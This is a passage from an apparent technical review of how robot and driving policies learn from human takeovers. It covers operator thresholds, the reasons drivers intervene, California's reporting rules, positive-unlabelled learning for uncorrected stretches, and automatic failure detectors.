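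Ren and colleagues also varied the number of shifts in a test on 594 scenes. The success rate was 75.25 per cent with a single shift of 0.5 seconds, 75.93 per cent with shifts up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.48 per cent with shifts up to 2.5 seconds. Nearly all the gain came from the two longest shifts, as one would expect if drivers were often about two seconds late. But when they kept all five shifts and removed the random variations of the model's plans, the rate fell to 73.23 per cent, so shifted corrections were not enough without other paths to choose from. In the 587-scene test, a version that droped both the shifts and the random variations, and chose only among the model's own 32 plans, reached 73.42 per cent. Ren and colleagues report no version that removes only the shifts and no repeated training runs, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from timing.

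Moving a correction earlier assumes that the reason for it was already present and detectable. If a pedestrian stepped into the road one second before the takeover, moving the correction two seconds earlier creates a training example in which the car brakes for an empty road. A policy trained on that example may learn to brake without cause, or to rely on an irrelevant detail that happened to be in view.

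The shifted path must also fit the road. At 10 metres per second, a car that turns two seconds early turns 20 metres before the corner. Ren and colleagues show shifted paths that leave the drivable area in a night-time right turn and on a curved ramp, which is one reason they score the candidates. Their limits on speed and heading are fairly loose, since a car can't instantly change its speed by 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour).

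Other road users are harder to account for. If the car had braked two seconds sooner, the driver behind might have braked too, and an oncoming car might have gone first. When Ren and colleagues shift a correction, they leave all surrounding traffic on its recorded course, and they describe the results as proposals for scoring, not as physically consistent simulations. In their driving test, the reconstructed car moves according to the new model but the other traffic also follows the log, so the 81.60 per cent doesn't measure how well the earlier manoeuvres would work among drivers who respond to them.

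## Operators who take over at different levels of risk

One safety driver brakes as soon as a lorry drifts towards the lane marking, while another waits until it crosses the line. Both logs show the same control-source flag. A training method that treats every takeover as a robot failure therefore also learns how cautious the operator was.

### Perceived risk and a personal threshold

Suppose that every situation has some level of risk $r$, which operator $i$ perceives with a random error. The operator takes over when the perceived risk exceeds a personal takeover threshold $\theta_i$. If the error follows a normal distribution with spread $\sigma_i$, then

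$$P_i(\text{takeover}\mid r)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\theta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the risk is exactly at the threshold. Only $r$ depends on the robot and its surroundings. The other two quantities belong to the operator.

In a hypothetical example, two operators each watch the same robot for 1,000 episodes, and the robot makes a real error in 100 of them.

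| | Cautious operator | Tolerant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in episodes with an error | 95 | 60 |
| Unneeded takeovers | 90 | 9 |
| All takeovers | 185 | 69 |
| Share of takeovers with a real error | 51% | 87% |
| Missed errors | 5 | 40 |
| Errors among the episodes without a takeover | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The robot looks 2.7 times worse under the cautious operator when judged by its takeovers. If a fleet tested its old policy with the cautious operator and its new one with the tolerant operator, takeovers would fall by 63 per cent even if the new policy were no better. This is confounding, because the operator affects the number of takeovers and also changes with the policy version.

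The two operators are almost equally good at telling errors from harmless behaviour. On a scale where the spread is 1 and a harmless episode has an average risk of 0, the cautious operator's 10 per cent rate of unneeded takeovers implies a threshold of 1.28, and the tolerant operator's 1 per cent implies 2.33. The errors they caught imply that a real error has an average risk of about 2.9 on the cautious operator's scale and 2.6 on the tolerant operator's. If the tolerant operator adopted the cautious operator's threshold but was no better or worse at recognising errors, they would take over about 180 times instead of 69.

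A low threshold can also hide progress. Suppose a better policy makes errors in 20 of 1,000 episodes, a fifth as many as before. The cautious operator would still take over 117 times, 98 of them unnecessarily. The tolerant operator's takeovers would fall from 69 to about 22.

Which operator does more harm depends on the training method. Expert Intervention Learning and action preference optimisation count the moments before a takeover as bad, so they penalise sound behaviour in 90 episodes from the cautious operator. The tolerant operator does more harm to methods that imitate uncorrected frames, because that operator's log contains 40 uncorrected errors. In human-gated DAgger, an unneeded takeover uses some of the operator's time and adds a demonstration that the policy may not have needed, but the demonstrated actions can still be good.

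If the two logs are pooled, 73 per cent of the takeovers come from the cautious operator. Any method that weights all takeovers equally will then mostly learn that operator's standard for when to take over.

### Evidence that thresholds matter

Spencer and colleagues tested five takeover thresholds in their driving simulator, setting the cost at which the simulated expert took over to values between −1 (quick to take over) and 1 (slow to take over). They compared the learners after 200 time steps, using the expert's own cost function on a fixed set of situations. Learning suffered at both extremes. The strictest expert corrected the car before it could reach a variety of states, so the learner needed more expert actions to improve. The most passive expert rarely stepped in, so the learner got few corrections and little indication of what was wrong.

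All five versions of the expert agreed on which actions were better, so the differences came from the threshold alone. But each learner had only one expert, so the sweep doesn't show the effect of mixing several thresholds in one dataset. For the real car, Spencer and colleagues told their human operator to take over as consistently as possible and left the study of operators with different thresholds to future work.

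*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much real operators differ. Three people with different amounts of teleoperation experience each supervised a robot arm hanging a mug on a rack, for three rounds of 25 attempts. Between rounds, the policy trained on that person's corrections. In the first round, one operator was in control for 34.6 per cent of the recorded execution and the other two for 16.1 and 16.4 per cent. Over all three rounds, the shares were 19.9, 11.8 and 14.7 per cent.

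The twofold gap in the first round is consistent with different thresholds, but slower corrections could also produce it, since the measure is time in control and not the number of takeovers. In later rounds, each operator supervised a different policy. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether their system works for people with varied experience and did not try to measure thresholds.

In a separate simulated comparison, Ai and colleagues had a person decide when to take over while a program carried out the corrections. After four rounds on a strawberry-picking task, human-gated DAgger succeeded in 92.8 per cent of trials and their version of Sirius in 78.8 per cent. Imitating all the recorded data, including everything the operator let pass, reached only 10.8 per cent, which Ai and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had learned from its own poor behaviour. On a second task, which involved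 opening a fridge and picking up a radio, imitating everything did almost as well as human-gated DAgger (88.0 against 90.0 per cent). The harm from uncorrected frames therefore depends heavily on the task or the type of policy, since the two tests differed in both. Each method also collected its own corrections, so more than the operator's threshold could vary between methods.

### Why drivers take over

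Risk is only one reason to take over. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) studied commuters recruited within the carmaker Porsche. The commuters used a function that controls the car's speed but not its steering. It keeps to the speed limit, slows down for bends and follows the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note describing what they had done, the situation, the reason and what they would have preferred.

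The final data covered 17 drivers, 92.8 hours and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes. With every driver weighted equally, the reasons were:

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic situation that the function isn't designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong information from the map, sign recognition or sensors | 12.3% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% |

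These categories don't separate safety from comfort, so the study can't show how many interventions prevented danger. Failures to detect a vehicle ahead, which can be dangerous, made up about 3 per cent of the total. In roughly a fifth of all interventions, the driver only moved a lever to change the target speed on a straight road, which is not strictly a takeover.

Most of those lever movements raised the target speed slightly above the legal limit. Counting every intervention as a failure would mean labeling the car's obedience to the limit as a mistake.

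Drivers also disagreed about which way to correct the same behaviour. Among the speed changes around bends, turns and roundabouts, 21.2 per cent were requests to take a turn more slowly and 21.0 per cent to take one faster. Pooling them trains the policy on contradictory corrections, although some of the disagreement may be due to differences between the turns, since the drivers had different commutes. Individual habits were also strong, with six of the 17 drivers making over 80 per cent of the interventions to slow down later before a lower speed limit.

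A person's threshold for taking over can also change. In preliminary tests, drivers who didn't know the function used it more cautiously and took time to start correcting behaviour that merely differed from their own style. Drivers were also more cautious on unfamiliar roads. Schwager and colleagues therefore chose experienced users on their daily routes, so the mix of reasons for takeovers might be different in a fleet with many new customers.

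A much larger dataset shows that perceived danger still influences takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assisted steering and speed control. Its analysis of driver behaviour excludes cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, or the context was unclear, leaving 6,206. So for most of the original 16,446 takeovers, the flag alone would have been a poor guide to how well the system was following the road.

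They measured risk by looming, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the remaining gap. A car that closes at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.1 per second. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, and used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before each takeover. Excess looming is their term for the amount by which actual looming exceeded the simulated value.

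Of the 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle, 308 ended in a disengagement. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter second by about 20 per cent. The link also held within individual drives, so it can't come only from cautious and relaxed drivers meeting different traffic.

However, adding excess looming raised the model's score only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Speed, gap and looming evidently leave much of the decision unexplained. Personal thresholds may explain some of the rest, but the model has no term for the individual driver, so it can't measure how much.

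### Deciding which takeovers to report

The same difficulty affects public statistics on self-driving cars. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved regulations, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace disengagement reports with reports of a narrower category, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road.

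Industry and other stakeholders had asked for the change to avoid excessive reporting of "routine, non-safety-related deactivations", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes the target as cases where a test driver took over in response to such a failure. Manufacturers file the reports, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that some of the new provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages.

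The new measure should exclude many takeovers that have nothing to do with safety. But the manufacturer has to judge whether a takeover was a response to a failure, and the control-source flag doesn't record this. If a test driver brakes for a cyclist half a second before the car would have braked, one company could call the takeover routine and another could report a failure.

The counts wouldn't be comparable even if a company judged every takeover correctly. In the two-operator example, removing every unneeded takeover would still leave 95 failures under the cautious operator and 60 under the tolerant one. The remaining difference comes from errors that the tolerant operator let pass, which the company can't recover by sorting takeovers.

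### Modelling the decision to take over

A training method can model how an operator decides to take over, rather than treat the takeover as proof that the robot failed. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) does this with a model from research on how people make choices. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and the decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do next.

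Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, with higher values better. The operator has an action in mind and compares it with the robot's expected behaviour, given by a mental model $\hat\pi$. The mental model is necessary because the operator must decide before seeing the robot's next action. The probability of a takeover ($\nu=1$) is

$$p(\nu=1\mid a,s)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

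The constant $c$ represents the effort of stepping in and works like a personal threshold. If the operator's action is better than the expected robot action by 2, the probability of a takeover is 84 per cent with $c=1$ and 16 per cent with $c=3$.

Nobody knows the operator's values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık remove $Q$ from the formula. They assume that the human policy $\pi_h$ chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The normalising factor is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels:

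$$\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

Averaging over the actions that the human might have in mind gives

$$p(\nu=1\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c\big)\Big]$$

During training, the robot's policy stands in for $\pi_h$ and a second network learns $\hat\pi$. The loss has two equally weighted parts, one for predicting at each step whether the human was in control and one for reproducing the human's actions. An uncorrected frame means only that the operator probably didn't expect the robot to do much worse than they would. This is weaker than calling the frame good, and it lets the policy learn from the frame without copying the robot's action.

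In simulation, MILE had the best or joint-best result on all four tasks, which included opening a drawer and inserting a peg. MILE had an advantage in this comparison because the simulated operators used the same takeover model that it assumes. In a test with a real arm and a real person, the robot had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while human-gated DAgger and the other imitation methods improved little.

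Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the takeover model on 10 people who supervised the block task without instructions on how often to step in. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. The participants intervened at a rate of around 30 to 40 per cent, so the second baseline is fairly easy to beat.

The method therefore works with more than one person, but it doesn't estimate how the people differ. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand for each task. In simulation they adjusted it to keep takeovers below 30 per cent. They list a single value for the block task and none for individual participants. They also fine-tuned the starting policy separately on each participant's recordings, so the study doesn't test training on a mixture of operators.

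A wrong value of $c$ could distort what the policy learns. If an operator is more cautious than $c$ implies, the model has to account for the extra takeovers in another way, for example by rating the robot's expected actions as worse than they are. The model also uses only the current state, so it can't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It assumes, too, that people know what the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants three attempts by the starting policy beforehand, which is much less experience than a fleet operator would have after a few weeks.

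### Asking for the reason

A reason code, such as the menu that Tesla shows its drivers, can help separate takeovers made out of preference from those made because of danger. If the cautious operator in the example honestly marked all 90 unneeded takeovers as preference, a training method could exclude them and keep the 95 that followed real errors. Reason codes can't help identify the tolerant operator's 40 missed errors, because the operator didn't take over after those errors and so had no reason to enter a code.

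The reasons Schwager and colleagues' drivers gave for taking over suggest different uses for the takeovers. Those caused by an accidental press of the pedal should be excluded from the data. A takeover because the system missed a vehicle is evidence of a detection fault, but little evidence of how well the system chooses its speed when it has correct information. Having to brake for a red light reflects a limit of the function those drivers were using, but the same takeover from a fully self-driving car would be evidence of a serious error.

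Takeovers that reflect a driver's preferences are worth keeping too, as long as the policy doesn't learn them as failures. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the function (rank correlation −0.60, 17 participants). The correlation was weaker, and could easily be due to chance, for situations the function was never meant to handle. Takeovers that reflect preferences therefore contain useful information about what individual drivers want, which may fit better in a personal setting than in a shared policy.

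Collecting good reasons from drivers takes work. The study began with 26 participants, and Schwager and colleagues excluded nine because of poor annotations, faulty recordings and other problems. They also converted the voice notes into labels by hand. A short menu of reasons would take less work, but a driver who braked out of fear may still select one that sounds like preference.

### Takeovers triggered by fixed rules

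A fleet could avoid personal thresholds by letting software decide when to take over. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, do this in a driving simulator. In their system, TakeVLA, a rule-based driving program with full knowledge of the simulated world monitors the policy and takes control for 2.5 seconds when any of these conditions holds:

- The car is following another vehicle, the program would slow down, and the policy has failed to respond for 0.5 seconds.
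- The car will collide within 1 second if everything keeps moving at its present velocity.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic after missing its chance to change lanes.

The same situation always gets the same treatment, and the log records which condition applied. Gao and colleagues use this information to write a short instruction for the policy, such as a warning to stop at once to avoid a collision. They attach it to the takeover and the second before it. The policy doesn't learn any driving actions from that second, because the program wasn't in control.

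These rules are consistent, but they define error narrowly. If a car is approaching a stationary vehicle 12 metres ahead at 10 metres per second, the collision is 1.2 seconds away and the collision rule doesn't apply yet, though many people would already have braked. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction doesn't meet any of the conditions, and neither does one that passes a cyclist too closely without being on course to hit them. Each rule acts like an operator with a fixed threshold, so it misses the same kinds of error in every car in the fleet.

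After three rounds, TakeVLA completed 73.73 per cent of test routes without a violation, up from 64.84 per cent for the original policy. The average time to collision with vehicles and other road users ahead rose by 11.76 per cent. In a separate test after one round, takeover data alone raised the success rate to 68.52 per cent. Rewriting the instructions to match the cause of the takeover lowered it to 68.04 per cent but raised a broader driving score from 86.22 to 86.73. Knowing the cause therefore added little by itself in this test, but Gao and colleagues also needed it to write instructions for the second before the takeover. Adding those instructions raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

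The experiments did not compare the rules with human takeovers, so they show that rule-based takeovers can be useful, but not that they work better than takeovers by people with varied thresholds. The rules also relied on perfect information from the simulator. On a real road, the same collision check would be affected by any mistakes in detecting other vehicles. Running the rules over old recordings would at least apply one standard to all operators. But if a cautious driver brakes two seconds before a collision would happen, the one-second rule never applies, so that driver's log would still look different from a tolerant driver's.

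### Estimating a threshold for each operator

None of the training methods described so far estimates a separate threshold for each operator. The closest is Zhu and colleagues' method of grading each takeover, which lets the tolerance vary between events. MILE could in principle replace its constant $c$ with a value $c_i$ for each operator, but the log would have to identify who took over.

Comparing operators' thresholds for taking over would also require them to face similar situations. If one person always supervises the busiest site, a high takeover rate could reflect a low threshold or a difficult site, and it would be impossible to tell which from the data. Assigning operators to robots at random would remove this problem on average. Alternatively, several operators could watch the same recordings and press a button when they would have taken over, although people may act differently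 when nothing is at stake.

A fleet doesn't need the threshold itself to correct its error counts. Suppose that a reviewer checks a random sample of each operator's episodes and estimates the chance $h$ that the operator takes over during a real error and the chance $f$ that they do so without one. If $t$ is the operator's overall takeover rate and $p$ is the robot's true error rate, then

$$t = ph+(1-p)f \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{t-f}{h-f}$$

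The robot's estimated error rate is now $(0.185-0.10)/(0.95-0.10)=0.10$ from the cautious operator's log and $(0.069-0.01)/(0.60-0.01)=0.10$ from the tolerant operator's log, or one episode in ten in both cases.

The reviewed sample provides a direct estimate of the error rate, so the formula is worth using only if $h$ and $f$ stay valid for later episodes that nobody reviews. They won't if operators change their thresholds as the robot improves. The tolerant operator's $f$ is also hard to measure, because a review of 200 episodes would find only about two unneeded takeovers. The reviewer also has a personal standard for what counts as an error, although using the same reviewer for everyone at least keeps it constant.

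The correction applies to totals and doesn't show which of the cautious operator's 185 takeovers were unneeded. A training method could instead weight each negative label by the share of that operator's takeovers that were needed, about 0.51 for the cautious operator and 0.87 for the tolerant one. That would reduce the influence of unneeded takeovers on average, but it would also weaken the label on every real error the cautious operator caught.

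## Stretches without a takeover: watched, missed and unwatched

The tolerant operator in the previous section's example let 40 errors pass in 1,000 episodes, and those episodes look the same in the log as the good ones. That operator was watching every episode, but when one person looks after several robots, or a driver looks at a phone, much of the recording may cover time when nobody was watching.

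A stretch without a takeover can therefore be any of four things:

- The policy behaved soundly.
- The policy made an error, and the operator saw it but tolerated it.
- The policy made an error that a watching operator didn't notice.
- Nobody was watching, whatever the policy did.

A missed error is one that a watching operator leaves uncorrected, either because they tolerated it or because they didn't notice it. Clearer instructions may change what an operator tolerates, but an operator who didn't notice the error needs a better view or fewer distractions. When no one is watching a segment, the lack of a takeover is no evidence about the policy.

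Wang and Zhou note that pressing a car's accelerator can override some driver-assistance systems without switching them off. A driver who speeds up a hesitant car this way has corrected it, but if the log stores only the control-source flag, the drive appears there as uninterrupted autonomy.

### How many errors pass as acceptable

Suppose a fleet cuts its log into stretches of equal length, say one minute. Let $f$ now stand for the share of stretches that contain an error, $w$ for the probability that somebody is watching a stretch, and $d$ for the probability that a watching operator takes over when there is an error, which requires both noticing the error and deciding to act. Suppose also that operators never take over unnecessarily, and that they are equally likely to watch stretches with and without errors.

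A takeover then needs an error, an observer and a response, which has probability $fwd$. An error passes without a takeover with probability $f(1-wd)$. Dividing this by the probability of no takeover gives

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{no takeover})=\frac{f(1-wd)}{1-fwd}$$

If $f=5\%$, $w=20\%$ and $d=80\%$, then 10,000 stretches contain 500 errors, of which 100 happen in front of an observer and 80 lead to a takeover. The other 420 errors, or 84 per cent, are in the 9,920 stretches without a takeover, so 4.2 per cent of those stretches contain an error. The rate across the whole log is 5 per cent, so the lack of a takeover only slightly lowers the chance that a stretch contains an error.

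| Stretches watched | Takeover during a watched error | Errors that pass as acceptable | Error rate without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 33% | 80% | 73% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 4.2% |
| 0% | – | 100% | 5.0% |

When people watch only a fifth of the stretches, even an operator who catches every error they see makes little difference.

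The damage depends on how a method uses uncorrected frames. Action preference optimisation gives them the same label as expert demonstrations, so it would make the actions in 420 errors more likely and the actions in only 80 less likely. Expert Intervention Learning would receive contradictory labels for the same mistake, roughly five "good enough" for every "bad", and would tend to learn the majority label.

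Missed errors should in principle affect RLIF less. If every error has the same 16 per cent chance of a takeover, the average penalty for an error shrinks from 1 to 0.16. Shrinking all penalties by the same factor doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, although the learner needs many more attempts to find it. The same applies to LaND's planner, because it only compares steering commands with one another.

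### Treating uncorrected stretches as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning is a branch of machine learning for data in which some members of one class are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. A protein missing from the database may play no part in this, or biologists may not have added it yet. In a takeover log, the positives are errors. Takeovers label some of them, and every other stretch is unlabelled and may still contain an error.

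Let $x$ describe a stretch, let $y=1$ if it contains an error, and let $s=1$ if a takeover occurred. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions:

$$p(s=1\mid x,y=0)=0,\qquad p(s=1\mid x,y=1)=c$$

The first rules out unneeded takeovers. The second, known as "selected completely at random", gives every error the same probability $c$ of receiving a label, whatever kind of error it is. In the fleet example $c=wd=0.16$. A takeover requires an error and a label, so $p(s=1\mid x)=p(y=1\mid x)\,c$, and therefore

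$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{p(s=1\mid x)}{c}$$

A fleet operator can train an ordinary classifier to predict takeovers and divide its output by $c$. If the classifier predicts a takeover in 8 per cent of stretches where the gripper approaches off-centre, the true error rate in those stretches is $0.08/0.16$, or 50 per cent. The division doesn't change how the stretches rank, so an operator who only wants to find the riskiest ones can skip it.

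The same result gives a weight for each stretch without a takeover:

$$p(y=1\mid x,s=0)=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p(s=1\mid x)}{1-p(s=1\mid x)}$$

For the off-centre approach, this comes to 0.46. Each such uncorrected stretch then enters the training data twice, once as an error with weight 0.46 and once as good behaviour with weight 0.54. If all stretches look alike, $p(s=1\mid x)$ is $fc$, and the expression reduces to the formula for the share of errors among uncorrected stretches.

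Estimating $c$ is difficult. Elkan and Noto average the classifier's predictions over labelled examples that it didn't train on. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where a fifth of the positives had labels, averaging over only 20 of these held-out examples gave 0.193, close to the true 0.2. But the method assumes that anything resembling a labelled example must be positive. Robot data often violates this assumption, because the same camera image can come before a good grasp or a failed one. The average is then too low, and the correction overstates the number of errors.

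*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that the data alone can't show whether labels are missing because positives are rare or because few positives get labelled. A fleet with takeovers in 0.8 per cent of its stretches could have an error rate of 5 per cent with $c=0.16$, or 1 per cent with $c=0.8$. To tell which, the fleet's operators need outside information about how often people watch and how many errors they miss.

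Elkan and Noto's correction also assumes that there are no unneeded takeovers. The cautious operator in the previous section took over in 18.5 per cent of episodes and caught 95 per cent of errors. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an error rate of 19.5 per cent, almost twice the true 10 per cent. The previous section's formula also subtracts the unneeded takeovers, and it is the same as Elkan and Noto's correction when there are none.

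### When some errors are easier to notice

Operators are more likely to take over when a robot drops a plate than when it closes a lid slightly crooked, so assuming a constant $c$ is rarely realistic. Bekker and colleagues describe the same problem in medical records, where people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor and receive a diagnosis.

Suppose 400 of the fleet's 500 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle. A watching operator takes over in 95 per cent of the obvious cases and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, which is still 80 per cent overall.

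| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 400 | 100 |
| Takeovers when people watch 20% of stretches | 76 | 4 |
| Estimate after dividing by 0.16 | 475 | 25 |
| Estimate with a separate probability for each type | 400 | 100 |

Dividing by 0.16 gives the right total but counts only a quarter of the subtle errors. A training method that relied on this adjustment would do little to reduce them. RLIF would also lose its protection, because the average penalty would now be 0.19 for an obvious error and 0.04 for a subtle one.

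Bekker and colleagues propose replacing $c$ with a propensity score $e(x)$, the probability that an error in situation $x$ gets a label. Each takeover then stands for $1/e(x)$ errors, of which $1/e(x)-1$ are hidden among the unlabelled examples. The method counts the takeover as an error with weight $1/e(x)$ and adds a copy marked "good" with the negative weight $1-1/e(x)$, which cancels the hidden errors on average. For subtle errors the score is 0.04, so the weights are 25 and −24. The estimate is right on average if the scores are true, but a single accidental takeover in a subtle situation would add 25 errors that never happened.

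If the scores are unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate them together with the classifier, but this works only if the chance of a label depends on fewer things than the error does. A fleet could let $e$ depend on the operator, the shift and the number of robots on the screen, while the error depends on what the robot was doing. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that people click on a search advert partly because of where it appears on the page. A robot whose video sits in the corner of a wall of screens may get fewer takeovers for the same reason.

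That approach can't work for the example above, where the chance of a takeover depends on the error itself. If takeovers are rare in some situation, the policy may be reliable there or its errors may be hard to see, and the log is consistent with both.

Attention causes a similar problem when nobody records it. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that even the weaker assumption behind propensity scores fails if labelling depends on variables missing from the data. Random lapses in attention would do little harm, since they only lower $c$. But people probably look away more during long, easy movements, so errors in those movements would receive too few labels.

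### Robot learning from unlabelled experience

Several robot-learning methods use positive-unlabelled learning, but they label good behaviour instead of errors. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, start from a method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own attempts and rewards the robot for looking like the expert. This works early on, when most of the robot's attempts fail. As the robot improves, its attempts start to resemble the demonstrations, and the classifier can tell them apart only by irrelevant details such as the lighting.

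Xu and Denil therefore treat the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If $\eta$ is the share of successes and $R^0$ is the average loss for calling an example a failure, then

$$(1-\eta)\,R^0(\text{failures})=R^0(\text{unlabelled})-\eta\,R^0(\text{successes})$$

The classifier can therefore learn to recognise failure without any labelled failures. With a flexible network, the right-hand side can become negative. This is impossible for a real loss and is a sign of overfitting, so the method stops it from falling much below zero. Xu and Denil report large improvements over the original approach, including on two camera-based manipulation tasks.

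The method still requires a value for $\eta$. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same equation and sets $\eta$ to 0.5 in every experiment. That may be tolerable for a mixed collection of attempts. But if a fleet made errors the labelled class instead, the corresponding share would be 5 per cent, and a value of 0.5 would be ten times too high.

Reversing the roles also makes the selection problem worse. An experimenter chooses which tasks to demonstrate, whereas the labelled errors in a takeover log are the ones that operators happened to see and act on. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) infers safety limits from safe demonstrations, and even there it avoids the constant-$c$ assumption as potentially unrealistic. It instead uses a two-step method that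 requires a clean separation between safe and unsafe states. None of these methods divides a takeover rate by the chance that an error leads to a takeover.

Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, come closest to the takeover setting. They treat the robot's uncorrected experience as unlabelled, on the grounds that an action needn't be optimal just because nobody intervened. Their method, SeRA, keeps the recorded observations but replaces the actions:

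1. After each round of corrections, the newest policy proposes new actions for the old observations. In round 20, for instance, it goes back over the recording from round 5.
2. The method compares this proposal with those of all the policies trained since that recording, and accepts it only if they largely agree. At the first disagreement in a sequence of actions, it rejects that step and everything after it.
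3. The policy then learns to choose any action within a certain distance of the accepted proposal. That distance equals the gap between the proposal and the original action. If they differ by 2 centimetres, anything within 2 centimetres of the proposal is allowed, and the original action lies right on the edge.

On a real tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, against 40 per cent for an earlier method that it extends. Both had the same human feedback and training budget. In simulation, SeRA also beat methods that copied the robot's old actions or copied the new proposals exactly.

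SeRA doesn't require a record of whether anybody was watching, which suits a fleet with many unwatched segments. But agreement between policies is weak evidence about missed errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that successive policies can share a mistake. If operators never correct a certain kind of error, later policies get little training against it, and their agreement will make the error look correct. The method also makes no use of segments that somebody watched closely without seeing anything wrong.

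### How well people watch

A takeover log isn't enough to measure $d$, because it contains only the errors that led to a takeover. Measuring $d$ requires a separate list of errors, such as one from the reviewed samples in the previous section.

The evidence from the robot experiments described so far is mostly anecdotal. For instance, Zhu and colleagues' operators sometimes failed to react in time, but that doesn't show how often. Their method could learn from unsupervised drives because a crash ended the drive, so the failure was labeled automatically. A crooked lid would not stop the robot, so that failure would not be labeled this way.

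The driving data have the same limitation. Wang and Zhou's study of how quickly cars close on the vehicle ahead included 1,579 episodes in which the driver-assistance system stayed on. Some of those drivers presumably judged the distance to be safe, and others may have been looking elsewhere. The published recordings include road video, pedal and steering inputs and many vehicle signals, but not the driver's face or gaze, so they can't show which drivers were watching. Wang and Zhou chose these episodes for comparison with the 308 that ended in a disengagement, so the two numbers don't give a takeover rate.

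There is better evidence on how people respond when a car asks them to take over. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. They also cite a review of 129 studies, which found that responses depended on urgency and on what else the driver was doing. The longest times don't prove inattention, because a non-urgent request gives people little reason to hurry. These studies also don't show how often a driver notices an error without a prompt, which is what $d$ measures.

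Supervising several robots also lowers $w$. An operator who divides their time equally between three robots watches each one for at most a third of the time, which in the fleet example leaves an error rate of 3.7 per cent among uncorrected stretches. Correcting one robot takes all of the operator's attention, so the others go unwatched. When Yu and colleagues ran three towel-folding robots at once, the operator supplied more than twice as much corrective data in the same time as with a single robot. Yu and colleagues treat a busier operator as a sign of efficiency, which makes sense for collecting corrections, but a busier operator also leaves software to find almost all the errors on the other robots.

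### Robots that ask for help

Software can monitor every robot all the time, so $w$ becomes 1 and $d$ depends on the failure detector. ARMADA, Yu and colleagues' system, calls an operator when an attempt looks too different from the expert demonstrations. Its reported accuracy of nearly 95 per cent is an average of two rates, the share of failing attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't. The same average can produce very different labels. In 1,000 attempts with 50 failures, for example:

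| | Detects 90% of failures, no false alarms | Detects all failures, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 45 | 145 |
| Alarms with a real failure | 100% | 34% |
| Failures without an alarm | 5 | 0 |
| Failure rate without an alarm | 0.5% | 0% |

Either result would be far better than having a person watch a fifth of the time. However, if an attempt reaches the maximum length without an alarm, ARMADA records it as a success, even if the detector missed a failure. It then starts the next attempt and adds the full recording to the training data. The detector also bases its alarm threshold on successful attempts, so failures recorded as successes could distort the threshold too. Adjusting the threshold after a miss helps only if somebody notices the miss.

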